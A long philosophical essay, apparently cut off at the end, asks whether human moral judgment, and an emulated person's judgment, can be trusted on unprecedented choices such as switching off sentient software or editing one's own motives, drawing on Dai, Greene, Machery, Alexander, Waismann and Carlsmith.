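# Reliability of Human Moral Judgment in Situations with No Historical Precedent

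## An emulated person facing choices no one has faced

Moral judgment, the ability to tell right acts from wrong ones, comes from inborn feeling, upbringing, law, custom and people's own mistakes. People use it mostly on familiar problems, such as promises, fair shares, injuries, and what parents and children owe each other. Philosophers and psychologists have long argued about how far to trust it even there. It is even less clear how reliable it is in an *unprecedented choice*, one that neither evolution, nor culture, nor the chooser's own experience has given people practice in making. A person whose mind runs as software and who holds a great deal of power is a useful extreme case because it isolates the problem.

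An *emulation* is a working software copy of a particular person's brain, which thinks and chooses as that person would. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish it from a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model would pick up the writer's style and opinions, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it wasn't there. They expect the diary model to break down in new situations, because a diary holds far less information than the brain behind it. An emulation should still behave like the original in those situations, because its behavior has the same underlying causes.

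Nobody is close to emulating a person. In September 2026 Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* presented the largest brain map to date, a wiring diagram of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. It covers 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*, while a human brain has about 86 billion. Within two weeks hobbyists had connected the fly's wiring to video games, and Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explained that no one had uploaded a fly. The map gives the number of connections between neurons, but not their exact strength, their delays or the electrical properties of the cells. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, reports that the best model of a roundworm can crawl but cannot learn, and that no mouse wiring map exists. Stanford researchers plan to spend five years collecting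 data for a "digital twin" of the human brain, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes open questions about whether that is feasible or useful. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, think detailed human emulations may be decades off, if they ever come. Advanced AI could shorten the wait, though the memo's guess is that the work would still take a year or more.

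The interest in copying a mind comes partly from AI safety. No one has managed to specify what people value precisely enough for a machine to follow, and copying a whole mind seems to make that unnecessary. *Everything and More*, a philosophy paper, quotes a parallel point about brains from Anders Sandberg, one of the field's founders. He said that engineers need to understand the parts and how they interact, but don't need to understand the whole completely. Likewise, copying a whole person would reproduce their kindness and sense of fairness without anyone having to define either. Zanichelli and colleagues list easier alignment with human values among the reasons people give for pursuing emulation.

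Some doubts about an emulated person's judgment concern whether the copy would be complete. *Everything and More* argues that a belief may well be only the role it plays in a person's thinking, but that this is much less plausible for motives and experiences, so a copy of the wiring might miss the very things people wanted to keep. Neuroscientists also disagree about what a copy would need. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists. About 70 percent agreed that long-term memories are stored mainly in neural connections and their strengths, but there was no clear consensus on which specific features matter.

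Even a perfect copy of a person would have judgment formed by ordinary human life. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* expresses doubt that such a copy would stay trustworthy in the extremely unusual circumstances it would meet. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of problem *distributional shift*, a change between the situations in which a system learned and those in which it is used. Testing the copy would not help much either. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) defines fidelity as how well the model's behavior corresponds to the original person's, and for a choice the original never faced, there is no behavior to compare.

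### Three choices without precedent

Bradley and Saad imagine an emulation, Emma, in 2080. Her makers erase her memory and adjust her parameters whenever she chooses badly, and they instill in her an aversion to reflecting on her own values. If Emma controlled these changes herself, she could delete her envy, reduce her fear of death or double her concern for strangers. People already change their own motives through therapy, religion, habit and drugs, but slowly and against resistance from the rest of their character. Emma could change hers in an afternoon, and her edited self would then judge the result.

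She could also create populations of minds. Bradley and Saad point out that emulations would be easy to copy, and in their story the makers let Emma split up a problem and give the pieces to copies that run just long enough to report a solution. If Emma were in charge, she would have to decide how many copies to make, how long they should last and what she owes them. No parent deciding whether to have a child has ever had to decide whether to create ten thousand at once, each with the parent's own memories, for an hour.

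The largest choice is how to allocate the resources of the cosmos. The Milky Way alone has at least a hundred billion stars, and an emulation with enough power and time would have to decide how to use their matter and energy. Wills, budgets and treaties offer some guidance, but they mostly divide things among people who already exist and can object. Most of the claimants in this case would exist only if the allocation led to their creation.

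### The game that evolved creatures

In 2018 the computer engineer Wei Dai described a much smaller case with some of the same difficulties. Dai was replying to someone who trusted gut feeling over theory, on the grounds that revulsion can serve as a safety check when a grand theory of society calls for killing a class of people. Dai answered that gut feelings come from a narrow range of experience, and offered a thought experiment. Someone playing a game on a very powerful computer discovers that the game has accidentally evolved a species of creatures that seem to be sentient. May the player switch the game off?

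Most people will have a *moral intuition* about this, a judgment that comes to mind without conscious reasoning. Probably it is that switching off the game would be a kind of killing. Dai then varied the case:

- The player saves the game before stopping it.
- The player saves it but never intends to run it again.
- Saving is impossible, but the player has the pseudorandom seed, a starting number from which the program would generate the same creatures again. The player may or may not plan to use it.
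- Every run of the game produces these same creatures, and other copies are running elsewhere in the galaxy, some of which will certainly run forever.
- Two copies with identical creatures are running on one computer, and the player wants to stop one.

Dai also asked what the player owes the creatures in general, and whether that means preventing their suffering or giving them happier lives than they would have had on their own.

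When an animal dies, its experience stops, the information that made it that particular animal disappears, it never comes back, and the world has one creature fewer. These variations separate those effects. Hardly anyone has needed to know which of them makes killing bad, because they normally occur together. General anesthesia is a partial exception, since it stops experience for a while and nobody minds. With a save file, the experience ends but the information remains, though to no effect if no one will ever open the file. The seed is a stranger case, because recreating the creatures from it means running their whole history again, including whatever they suffered the first time. If copies exist elsewhere, the universe loses one instance of something it still has. On the shared computer, it isn't obvious that there were ever two sets of creatures.

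A player who leaves the game on out of caution may still be making a mistake. As Dai anticipated, if stopping is fine, then refusing to stop ties up resources that could have created more value elsewhere. On a home computer the waste is an electricity bill, but human-sized minds would be far more expensive to run. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the running cost of one emulation at roughly $40,000 an hour at 2026 cloud prices, or about $350 million a year for each mind left running. And if the creatures' lives are mostly miserable, leaving the game on is crueler than stopping it.

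Something a little like Dai's case has now happened with a simulated fly. In *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, Webb (2026) described watching the fly-brain game demos with "moral queasiness" and not being sure why. Webb thought the simulated fly was unlikely to be sentient, and Mineault flatly denies that it is conscious. Webb then compared the games to eating meat, destroying ants' nests and testing on animals, and decided that they should continue but with more respect, partly because the next copied brain might be a cat's or a baby's. This is one blogger's reaction to a month-long fad, and it proves little. Still, Webb felt uneasy before having a reason, and then drew reasons from older practices. An emulated person would probably also start with a feeling and look to older practices for reasons.

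### Reliability, determinacy and acceptability

An answer to one of Dai's questions can fail in several ways that are easy to confuse. One is a lack of *reliability*, which is how far a judgment tracks what it should. Suppose a player believes that stopping the game is fine if and only if someone will resume it, and that everyone concerned, including the creatures, would agree once they understood the matter. She willingly presses a button labeled "pause" but refuses to press the same button when it is labeled "terminate". Her values contain a good answer, but her judgment doesn't dependably reach it.

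*Determinacy* is whether a person's values settle an answer at all. Suppose the same player considers the two identical copies on one computer. Everything she cares about, including loss, suffering and broken plans, might leave open whether stopping one copy harms anybody. She says so every time, however anyone words the question, and everyone affected could live with either outcome. Her judgment is working well, but there is no answer for her to find.

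An answer is *acceptable* if the person and others affected would still endorse it after understanding it and its results. Another player is certain that only flesh-and-blood creatures matter morally. This player gives the same verdict from one day to the next and has values that settle all of Dai's questions, but deletes the creatures to free up disk space. The creatures would have objected, and so would many humans.

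Whether that last player's judgment is reliable depends on what a moral judgment is supposed to track, and philosophers disagree about this. *Moral realists* hold that there are moral facts which don't depend on what anyone thinks or wants. If one of those facts is that sentient software matters, the player is wrong in much the way that someone who miscounts is wrong, even if they give the same answer every time. *Anti-realists* deny that there are such facts, but many of them still think a person's judgment can be mistaken by the standard of that person's own *idealized values*, meaning what the person would value after some improvement, such as full information or long reflection. On a common account, reflection should end in *reflective equilibrium*, the state someone reaches by adjusting principles and case judgments to each other until they agree. Realists also use this method to look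 for the moral facts. On this kind of anti-realism, the player is mistaken only if reflection would have led them to care about the creatures; otherwise their judgment is reliable, even though it is dreadful.

### Testing judgment without an answer key

Neither camp has a list of right answers to check people's judgments against, so psychologists ask the same question twice and change only something irrelevant. A *framing effect* is a change in judgment caused by rewording a case without changing the facts. An *order effect* is a change in judgment about a case caused by which other case came before it. Someone who answers yes to one version and no to the other has got one of them wrong, even if no one can say which.

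We can calculate a minimum error rate from how much the wording changes people's answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70 percent of one random group approve of "pausing" Dai's game and 40 percent of another approve of "ending" it, where both words describe the same act. If there is a single right answer for everybody, as realists usually suppose, and it is yes, then 30 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second are wrong, an average of 45 percent. If the right answer is no, the average is 55 percent. An anti-realist may let the right answer differ from person to person, which lowers the minimum. At least 30 percent of people would change their answer with the wording, and each of them is wrong under one wording or the other, so at least 15 percent of all the answers are wrong, which is half the gap between the groups. The true figure could be much higher.

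This assumes that the question has a right answer. If a person's values don't determine one, neither yes nor no is wrong, and the mistake is thinking that the question was settled.

Inconsistent answers are much stronger evidence about the reliability of someone's moral judgment than consistent ones are. The player who thinks only biological creatures matter morally would pass every wording test, even if that view is wrong. The tests also rely on moral judgment, because someone has to decide which details are irrelevant. Nearly everyone agrees that a button's label can't affect whether the creatures may be switched off. People disagree about whether a save file affects it, so a player who answers differently with and without one has not contradicted themselves.

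## Arguments that judgment fails outside the conditions that formed it

Even without tests, there is reason to doubt people's moral judgment about unprecedented choices, because they learn their moral reactions from particular kinds of cases. A reaction that works well in those cases may be useless or harmful in others. The British philosopher R. M. Hare argued in 1981 that upbringing fits moral intuitions to the situations people are likely to meet, so those intuitions carry little weight in far-fetched ones. Peter Singer argued in 2005 that some moral intuitions are left over from our evolution in small groups. Later writers have developed the argument in more detail, but they disagree about what goes wrong and what people should rely on instead.

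### Greene's "cognitive miracle"

In 2014 Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist who came from philosophy, published *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*. Greene compares the mind to a camera. Quick emotional reactions are like the automatic settings, which are efficient but inflexible. Conscious reasoning is like manual mode, which is slow and adjustable. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, quotes the core of the argument, which goes roughly like this:

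1. Automatic reactions work well only where trial and error has shaped them.
2. The trial and error can be our ancestors' (a genetic fear of snakes), our culture's (a fear of guns in someone no gun has ever harmed) or our own (a fear of hot stoves). Nobody knows of any other source.
3. An "unfamiliar" problem is one with which people have inadequate experience of these kinds.
4. So it would be a "cognitive miracle" if people had reliably good instincts about unfamiliar moral problems. They should rely less on automatic reactions to them and more on conscious reasoning.

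Greene also argues, more controversially, that unfamiliar problems favor *consequentialism*, the view that only the consequences of an act make it right or wrong. He bases this on brain scans of people answering moral questions such as whether to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one, which most people would do, or push a man off a footbridge to stop it, which most wouldn't. Greene and colleagues concluded from the scans that judgments based on rights and duties come from the automatic system, while judgments that weigh lives saved against lives lost come from conscious reasoning.

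This part of the argument has serious problems. Dale points out that the supposed reasoning network includes the posterior cingulate cortex, which researchers mainly associate with emotion. Dale and Gawronski, in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, note that many cognitive scientists reject the two-system theory on empirical grounds. But the four steps above don't depend on which brain region does what, and someone who believes firmly in rights could accept all of them.

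### Whether anyone can tell which problems are unfamiliar

Dale's main objection is to the word "unfamiliar". Greene's example of an unfamiliar problem is learning to drive, but a learner already has hand-eye coordination and a sense of distance, and has probably spent years as a passenger and played with toy cars. If any relevant experience makes a problem familiar, then every problem is familiar. But no two decisions are exactly alike, so if any novelty is enough to make a problem unfamiliar, they all are. Familiarity also varies from person to person. Climate change is new to our species, but the daughter of climate scientists may have thought about it all her life. Dale doesn't see where anyone could draw the line, and thinks we should abandon the concept.

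The philosopher Stephen Butterfill raises another difficulty in the lecture notes *Cognitive Miracles*. Whether someone's experience is adequate depends on how their quick mental processes use it. For example, people who have never seen a cartoon can easily follow the movement in one, because our quick sense of how objects move relies on a few simple principles that are false as physics but also work for drawings. In ethics, we know little about how quick mental processes use experience.

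Dale's objection is more damaging to Greene's examples than to the choices an emulation might face. Many useful words have borderline cases, and deciding what to do with a galaxy is clearly unfamiliar. Butterfill also offers a rule from the psychologist Robin Hogarth that works without a definition of "unfamiliar": trust an intuition when past experience is representative of the situation and has come with plenty of valid feedback. The emulation's choices do badly by this rule because little in its past resembles them. The feedback would also come from a self it had already edited or, for a galaxy, might arrive many thousands of years late.

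Greene suggests treating disagreement as a sign that a problem is unfamiliar. If two well-informed people disagree about what to do, their instincts probably conflict, and at least one person's instincts are misfiring. Dale replies that people also disagree about familiar problems. Agreement doesn't show that instincts are reliable either, since everyone's could misfire in the same direction.

The cartoons weaken Greene's argument because they show that a quick process can work in a new setting without a miracle. Perhaps people's dislike of suffering rests on a principle simple enough to carry over to software minds. In *Which Moral Scenarios Are Unfamiliar?* Butterfill adds that even a bizarre case may consist of familiar parts. Hardly anyone has stood on the footbridge, but most people know about betrayal, using others as tools, and situations with no good option. Butterfill also warns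 that combining familiar parts can produce something unfamiliar. And cartoons are a favorable example, because artists draw them to suit our expectations, and nobody does that for moral problems. So inexperience removes a reason to trust an intuition but doesn't show that the intuition is wrong.

### Railton's defense of learned intuition

The philosopher Peter Railton thinks this approach underrates intuition. *The rat-a-gorical imperative* (Greene, 2017) retells his story of a defense attorney who has overwhelming evidence but senses that she is losing the jury. She feels that she should drop her usual cool, meticulous style and speak from the heart. She does, and wins. Her feeling came from years of dealing with people, not from reflex, and it made her more flexible. Railton cites neuroscience showing that the systems behind such feelings in humans and other mammals take in a wide range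 of evidence.

Greene agrees about the learning but says it needs two things: a representative set of cases, and feedback that matches what the learner really values. Learning to fish in the Caribbean may prepare someone for the Mediterranean, but not for ice fishing in Manitoba. Greene illustrates both requirements with rats. In a well-known experiment, researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, then let it eat until it is full and return it to the lever. Under some conditions it starts pressing again, because it has learned to value pressing the lever even when it doesn't want the food. Greene's second rat is imaginary. Its favorite food contains a slow poison that it can't taste, so it finds eating rewarding even though the food is killing it.

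Greene argues that the footbridge case puts people in the position of a rat that has learned to press a lever and keeps pressing after it stops being useful. Pushing people off high places almost always ends badly, so we learn to recoil from it, and we still recoil when a philosopher stipulates that this time the push will have the best possible result. Greene imagines three rat philosophers at the lever. One presses out of duty and another out of good character, while the third notices that pressing does nobody any good and stops.

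An emulation could easily end up like the second rat. If each small edit to its motives left it feeling calmer and more confident, it would keep being encouraged to continue, regardless of how the edits affected its judgment.

Greene also distinguishes flexibility in learning from flexibility at the moment of choice. A feeling may reflect decades of varied experience and still be impossible to adjust on the spot. Someone in the footbridge case can override their horror but can't make it go away. Slow deliberation doesn't necessarily help, because a misleading feeling can dominate the conclusion. Railton doesn't dispute most of this, and accepts that unrepresentative experience produces unrepresentative feelings. Greene says the two differ mainly in emphasis.

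Only one part of Railton's defense survives, the claim that people can acquire new intuitions. The attorney could read the jurors' faces within minutes. An emulated person who made unprecedented choices in small, reversible steps might also acquire intuitions about them. But people can learn from practice only about things with visible results. For example, a player could stop Dai's evolved creatures a thousand times without finding out whether stopping them is a kind of killing.

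### Explaining an intuition away

An *evolutionary debunking argument* is an attempt to discredit a moral judgment by showing that evolution would have given it to us whether or not it was correct. Lott (2016), in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?*, discusses an example of Greene's. Joe and Jane are siblings who grew up apart. They meet as adults, fall in love and take precautions against having children. Greene argues that our revulsion at incest evolved to prevent birth defects, and that since these aren't an issue for Joe and Jane, we shouldn't condemn them unless we have some other reason to.

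Lott answers that the argument depends entirely on the clause about other reasons. If there is a good reason to condemn incest, for instance that it damages family relationships, the evolutionary story doesn't refute it. If there isn't one, that lack is enough to reject the condemnation without the evolutionary story. At most, the story gives us a reason to look for a justification. Railton makes a related point about a similar pair of siblings, who slept together once as adults and came to no harm. People condemn them and can't explain why, but the siblings still risked their relationship, so the reaction may not be stupid.

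Lott seems right about cases where people can state their reasons. In an unprecedented choice, though, an unexplained feeling may be the only evidence available, and then its source matters. Suppose someone hates the idea of stopping Dai's creatures only because they have big eyes and squeak. The aversion would disappear if the same program displayed the creatures as rows of text, so it is poor evidence that stopping them is wrong, though this doesn't show that stopping them is fine.

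A debunking argument that rejects a judgment merely because it evolved would also have to reject our views on cruelty and cheating, which evolution presumably shaped too. To avoid this, the argument has to show some mismatch between the conditions that produced the feeling and the case at hand, so it again depends on Greene's premise about experience.

### Machery's disturbing cases

Edouard Machery reaches a similar conclusion about imaginary cases without relying on any theory of emotion. In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017) Machery argues against using thought experiments as evidence for philosophical theories. Slightly condensed, the argument is:

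1. Experiments show that people's judgments about most of the philosophical cases tested depend on who they are, or on the order and wording of the cases, which makes the judgments unreliable.
2. If so, judgments about most other philosophical cases are probably unreliable too.
3. People should suspend judgment about a kind of case if most judgments of that kind are probably unreliable.
4. So philosophers should suspend judgment about a philosophical case unless they know it to be an exception.

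Machery thinks people are pretty good at telling right from wrong in everyday life. He argues that their judgment is less reliable in philosophers' cases because these have what he calls "disturbing properties": they are unusual, they split up features that normally go together, and their story details are hard to separate from the point at issue.

Dixon (2024), in *X-Phi within its proper bounds*, uses the example of the experience machine, a device that would give someone a lifetime of pleasure in a virtual world. People normally get much of their pleasure from achieving things, but the machine provides the pleasure without the achievement. Philosophers separate such features on purpose because rival theories tend to agree about ordinary life. They can tell which theory is better only by using strange cases, much as physicists need artificial experiments to decide between theirs.

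Cappelen, in *Experimental Philosophy Without Intuitions*, objects that unusual cases can be easy to judge. Nobody has met an orange elephant, but we can easily imagine one running. Machery answers that an elephant's color isn't "germane" to the judgment. Cappelen complains that Machery never explains the word, and offers a case where color is clearly germane. If a room contains one orange elephant and three of other colors, and seven more orange ones walk in, we can easily tell that eight are orange. Cappelen also finds it odd that Machery can recognize unusual cases so confidently if unusualness makes judgment unreliable.

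This is a good reply to the claim that rarity causes the trouble. Cappelen says it also answers the claim that judgment fails when features that normally occur together are separated, but he leaves that "as an exercise for the reader", and the reply works less well there. Orange elephants are easy to judge because everything else about them is normal. Suppose instead that a machine scans an elephant, destroys it and builds an exact duplicate next door. It is hard to say whether the duplicate is the same elephant, whatever its color, because the old memories and habits are now in a new body, and until now they always stayed with the old one. Many of the choices an emulation would face raise the same difficulty.

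Dixon objects that Machery's argument defeats itself. Machery needs general claims about what is wrong with unreliable judgments and when to suspend them, and philosophers normally defend such claims with the kind of case that Machery wants them to give up. Machery has replied to earlier critics who made similar charges. The objection may well defeat a general skepticism about philosophy, but it does little against the modest rule that nobody should rely heavily on an answer that changes with the wording. Machery's advice to suspend judgment is harder to follow outside philosophy. A philosopher can suspend judgment about the experience machine forever, but someone whose computer is running a population of creatures has to either stop it or let it run.

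### Alexander's diverging systems

The blogger Scott Alexander's version of the argument is about moral principles as much as feelings. *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) starts with happiness. Scandinavian countries rank highest when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when the question is about positive emotion, and African countries when it is about meaning. A child learns the word "happy" from examples like a millionaire with a loving family, and "sad" from examples like a prisoner in chronic pain. These examples don't settle whether happiness means a high rating or positive emotion, but years later she will still have an opinion about whether Finns are happier than Costa Ricans.

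Alexander thinks that people learn morality from ordinary examples, that many different rules fit those examples equally well, and that the rules give different answers in extreme cases. People who have always agreed may therefore disagree completely in those cases. For example, utilitarians, who want to maximize total happiness, and religious believers both favor charity and oppose robbing the poor. Taken to the limit, utilitarianism leads to a universe full of rats on heroin, and the religious view leads to endless songs of praise inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Alexander compares this to the San Francisco Bay Area's train lines, which share a track as far as West Oakland and then go to opposite ends of the map. A single person may also have learned several of these rules at once, and will then find the extreme result of each one repugnant.

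The title refers to a milder statistical effect. Arm strength and grip strength go together, but the person with the strongest arm usually doesn't have the strongest grip. Suppose that two moral criteria, say happiness and fairness, each score the available options along a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and that the scores have a correlation of 0.9, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Pick two options at random. The difference in their happiness scores and the difference in their fairness scores also follow normal curves with a correlation of 0.9. The criteria rank the two options alike when both differences have the same sign, and the probability of that is

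1/2 + arcsin(0.9)/π ≈ 0.86.

So the criteria agree about 86 percent of the time, and people who used different ones might live together for years without noticing much disagreement. The criteria agree less often on which of many options is best. The chance that the same option comes first on both is only about 48 percent with a hundred options and about 20 percent with a million, and it keeps falling towards zero as options are added. The happiest option scores on average only 0.9 times as high for fairness as for happiness, and the more options there are, the more likely it is that another option is fairer.

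This is less bad than it sounds. The happiest of a million options would be nearly 5 standard deviations above average for happiness and typically about 4.4 above average for fairness. About six of the million would be fairer, so someone who cared only about fairness would have little reason to object to that option.

Alexander noticed this problem and doubted that "tails" was the right metaphor. A religious believer would consider turning all matter into blissful nervous tissue an abomination, not a close second best. For that to happen, the correlation itself has to break down. If it fell to zero among the new options, the criteria would rank half of all pairs the same way, and the happiest option would, on average, be of only average fairness. At a correlation of minus 0.9, they would rank 14 percent of pairs the same way, and the happiest option would be among the most unfair of the million.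 We can't tell from ordinary life which of these will happen, because a correlation among ordinary options describes only those options.

There is some reason to expect moral judgment to break down in an emulation's case. Happiness and fairness go together partly because people resent unfair treatment. An emulation that could edit minds could remove the resentment and create a population that was happy but badly treated. Alexander gives the similar example of utilitarianism, which works tolerably well while creating and destroying people is hard, but splits into versions with opposite and awful recommendations once it becomes easy.

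Commenters on Alexander's essay reasonably asked why he feels disgust at both outcomes, rather than indifference, if he has no underlying moral system that covers these cases. Another reader replied that disgust is only a first reaction, which people often overrule when they think. A third proposed scaling the rival systems so that their scores match in ordinary life, then choosing the option whose lowest score from any system is highest. That would avoid the abominations, but it would also block any improvement that even one system scored very low, so a lot would depend on who chose the systems.

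Moral realists face this problem too, although Alexander says it arises only for people who think morality depends on our own conception of it, and that anyone else should just do what is actually ethical. Realists still have to find out what is ethical, and they learned to recognize it from the same ordinary examples as everyone else.

### Dai's analogy with machine learning

Dai's version, also from 2018, is the most pessimistic. It compares human values to the machine-learning systems of the time:

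1. Systems that learn from examples often fail under distributional shift. They also have *adversarial examples*, inputs that someone has altered, often only slightly, so that the system gets them wrong.
2. Humans are partly made of learning systems too, and evolution "designed" them with no foresight.
3. So human values probably make sense only in a small region of possible situations, and outside it they give more or less random answers.

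Dai came to think that people behave sensibly only in a small range of situations and badly outside it, having previously thought of human moral failings as something like software bugs, which show up in rare cases. New technology could push people out of that range faster than their moral development could keep up. Searching for whatever people most want could make matters worse by turning up the moral equivalent of adversarial examples, such as a far more addictive video game or a wrong but irresistible argument. Dai was worried about AI systems doing this to people, but an emulation with access to its own motives could also do it to itself.

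An image classifier is wrong when it disagrees with us about what is in the picture. Someone asked Dai what a person's values would have to disagree with to be wrong in this way. Dai had no formal answer, but thought it wouldn't be right to treat random behavior as somebody's real values and try to maximize it. That seems reasonable, though it requires a way to tell a random answer from a sincere but surprising one.

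The AI researcher Rohin Shah thought the analogy was weaker than it looked. People can reason explicitly and have some idea of what they don't know, so they should often notice when a case is strange. Shah expected snap value judgments to be "horribly wrong" outside current environments, but wasn't convinced that explicit reasoning would be, because it has worked well in environments very unlike the one our ancestors evolved in. Adversarial examples, by contrast, fool classifiers with inputs very close to their training data. Dai replied that reasoning might eventually reach the right answer, given time and friendly people to talk to, but often goes wrong before then. Dai also argued that reasoning has its own adversarial examples, including successful ones such as Nazism and cults.

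Shah's point is the best reason for optimism in this debate, but reasoning has succeeded most clearly where failures expose mistakes, as when a badly designed bridge falls down. Ethics has no equivalent check, although it does have a few encouraging precedents. Greene points out that the founding utilitarians opposed slavery and defended the rights of women, animals and even gay people when most of their contemporaries didn't. They reached these views partly by following an argument against prevailing intuition, but they were applying it to creatures that already existed and could visibly suffer.

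Vladimir Slepnev, whom Dai was answering with the story of the evolved game, took the opposite view and trusted gut feeling over reflection. Slepnev's example was revulsion at a theory that calls for mass killing. Massacres and theories that excuse them have a long history, so this revulsion is based on plenty of experience and should count heavily against any theory that ends in a massacre, even a new one. It offers much less help with unprecedented choices, such as whether to pause a program or copy a mind. Dai later came round to a compromise in which feeling and reasoning check each other, but pointed out that both can be wrong in the same direction and that it isn't clear what to do when they conflict.

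Greene would have an emulated person rely more on reasoning, and Slepnev would have the person stop when reasoning leads somewhere horrible. If Alexander is right, neither policy is safe. Reasoning from principles leads people to rats on heroin, and people who go by their feelings object to the alternatives as well as to the rats.

These four arguments shouldn't count as four separate pieces of evidence, because Greene, Alexander and Dai all start from the limited range of cases that people learn from. That premise holds up well, but it doesn't show that an emulated person's answer to an unprecedented choice would be wrong. It does give the person good reason to distrust a feeling of certainty about the choice, since people acquired that feeling in situations where they had practice.

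## Whether a person's values contain an answer

Someone who distrusts their certainty will probably want to think longer about the choice, but thinking longer helps only if there is an answer to find. For example, perhaps neither the meaning of "killing" nor anything the person cares about settles whether stopping a copied mind is killing.

### Words made for other cases

In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann asked how anyone could be completely certain of a statement like "There is a cat next door". A doubter can go and look, stroke the animal and make it purr. But if it later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying, would it be a peculiar cat or some new species? Waismann thought that nothing people have said or done with the word "cat" decides this, and he called this feature of the word *open texture*. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) says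 a word has open texture if there could be a thing for which neither the word's established use nor any non-linguistic fact determines whether the word applies.

Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but we can make it precise by agreeing to call a man tall if he measures at least 1.835 meters. We can't do the same for "cat", because we don't know what the next strange cat will do. Shapiro and Roberts take a real example, "mother", from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. The woman who produced the egg was once always the woman who carried the child, and usually the one who raised it. Now these can be three people, and it is fruitless to ask which is the real mother. Shapiro and Roberts explain that people use some words on the assumption that certain things go together, and the open texture shows when they no longer do. A community can then rule on the new case,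 let the word take on several meanings, or coin terms such as "gestational mother".

*The Meaning of a Word*, by the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, imagines a cat that lives with someone in friendship for four years and then delivers a bitter speech of denunciation. Austin argues that we can't properly call it a real cat or deny that it is one, because people designed both descriptions for other situations. He rejects the idea that one description must be true and we just can't be sure which. All anyone can do is set out the facts at length. Similarly, if a visitor calls on a man who has just died, it would be wrong to say either that he is at home or that he isn't.

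Austin is clearer than Waismann about what has gone wrong. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticizes Waismann for not properly separating questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. We can't rule out that the cat will grow tomorrow because our knowledge is limited. But if it does grow and no description of it is correct, the limit is in our language, and learning more about the cat may not help.

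"Death", "person" and "consent" would all run into this trouble if minds were software. When someone dies, heirs inherit, marriages end, and prosecutors may bring a murder charge. Suppose the makers of Emma, the emulation in Bradley and Saad's story, pause her for thirty years and keep the file. It isn't clear whether her heirs get her house, or whether she gets it back if her makers restart her. "Person" depends on people being easy to count, but if Emma splits into a thousand copies on election day, nobody knows how many votes she has. "Consent" depends on the same person agreeing to something and undergoing it. Suppose Emma agrees on Monday to let her makers copy her, put the copy to work and delete it on Tuesday night. By Tuesday night the copy, which remembers agreeing, has changed its mind, but Emma hasn't. It isn't clear whether the copy has withdrawn its consent or never gave any.

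Many philosophers think words like "gold" have no open texture, because science can discover what they refer to, as chemists discovered that gold is the element with atomic number 79. Someone might hope for a similar discovery about death. Shapiro and Roberts neither accept nor reject the philosophers' theory, but they point out that how we classify things depends on what we are doing. Cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, and biologists group them with oranges. Doctors, mourners and probate courts all use the word "death", and they could reasonably want to apply it differently once the body, the memories and the running program are separated.

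New vocabulary would help with some of this. Lawyers could distinguish "stopped" from "erased" and write a rule for each. But someone who knows exactly what has happened to a copy still has to decide whether to keep paying for its storage. People's values may also cover cases that their language doesn't. Many people would be horrified by the copy's deletion, whatever it was called. The lack of words matters most to people whose values consist of rules stated in the existing ones, such as "never kill a person", because they can't apply the rule when it is unclear whether "kill" or "person" fits the case. Whether they have anything else to guide them depends on what a person's values are.

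### What an improved self would want

One popular view is that a person's true values are their idealized values. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who is sympathetic to this view but has many doubts about it, called it *idealizing subjectivism* in 2021. On his definition, something is valuable in itself, relative to a particular person, if and only if (and because) that person would have certain attitudes towards it after some process of idealization. The attitudes might be desires, judgments or commitments, and the process might give the person full information, a better imagination, more consistency or more time to argue. The word "because" distinguishes this view from realism. Realists can agree that a perfectly informed person would value the right things, but they think the person would be recognizing a value that was already there.

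Anti-realists like the view because it ties value to what moves people but still lets people be wrong about what they should value. Carlsmith's examples include Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy but doesn't know it is a simple, unconscious robot. Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano. He knows the money could save several people from malaria, and he would donate it if he imagined their lives more vividly. Harriet wants a co-worker to fail and suffer, but wishes she didn't.

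Only Alfred is making a simple mistake. He wants a happy animal and has a false belief about how to achieve that. Denny already knows the facts. Harriet has two conflicting desires, and anyone who calls one of them the error is taking sides. Carlsmith suspects that much of the view's appeal comes from cases like Alfred's, although it is mostly needed for cases like Harriet's.

Some philosophers doubt that a subjectivist has any reason to idealize. David Enoch (2005) compared idealizing to charging the batteries in a watch, which makes sense because the time is independent of the watch. If the watch's reading *made* it noon, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that a desire based on false beliefs isn't really a desire for the thing as it is. Someone running a careful ice cream tasting can have the tasters cleanse their palates, so that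 they know what each flavor is like, without having any opinion about which flavor ought to win. This seems right, but it justifies only better information about the options, which would help Alfred, and perhaps Denny, but not Harriet.

### Carlsmith's doubts

Carlsmith starts with a robot, Clippy, whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" in a special slot for its goals. They can make Clippy as clever and well informed as they like and check that the slot still contains the same goal. Humans have no such slot, and their beliefs, habits, wants and ways of thinking are all mixed together. So nobody can require an idealization procedure to leave a person's values unchanged, because on this view the values are whatever the procedure produces. Even an engineer who could inspect an emulated mind in complete detail would find the same mixture, and would still have to decide which parts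 count as values.

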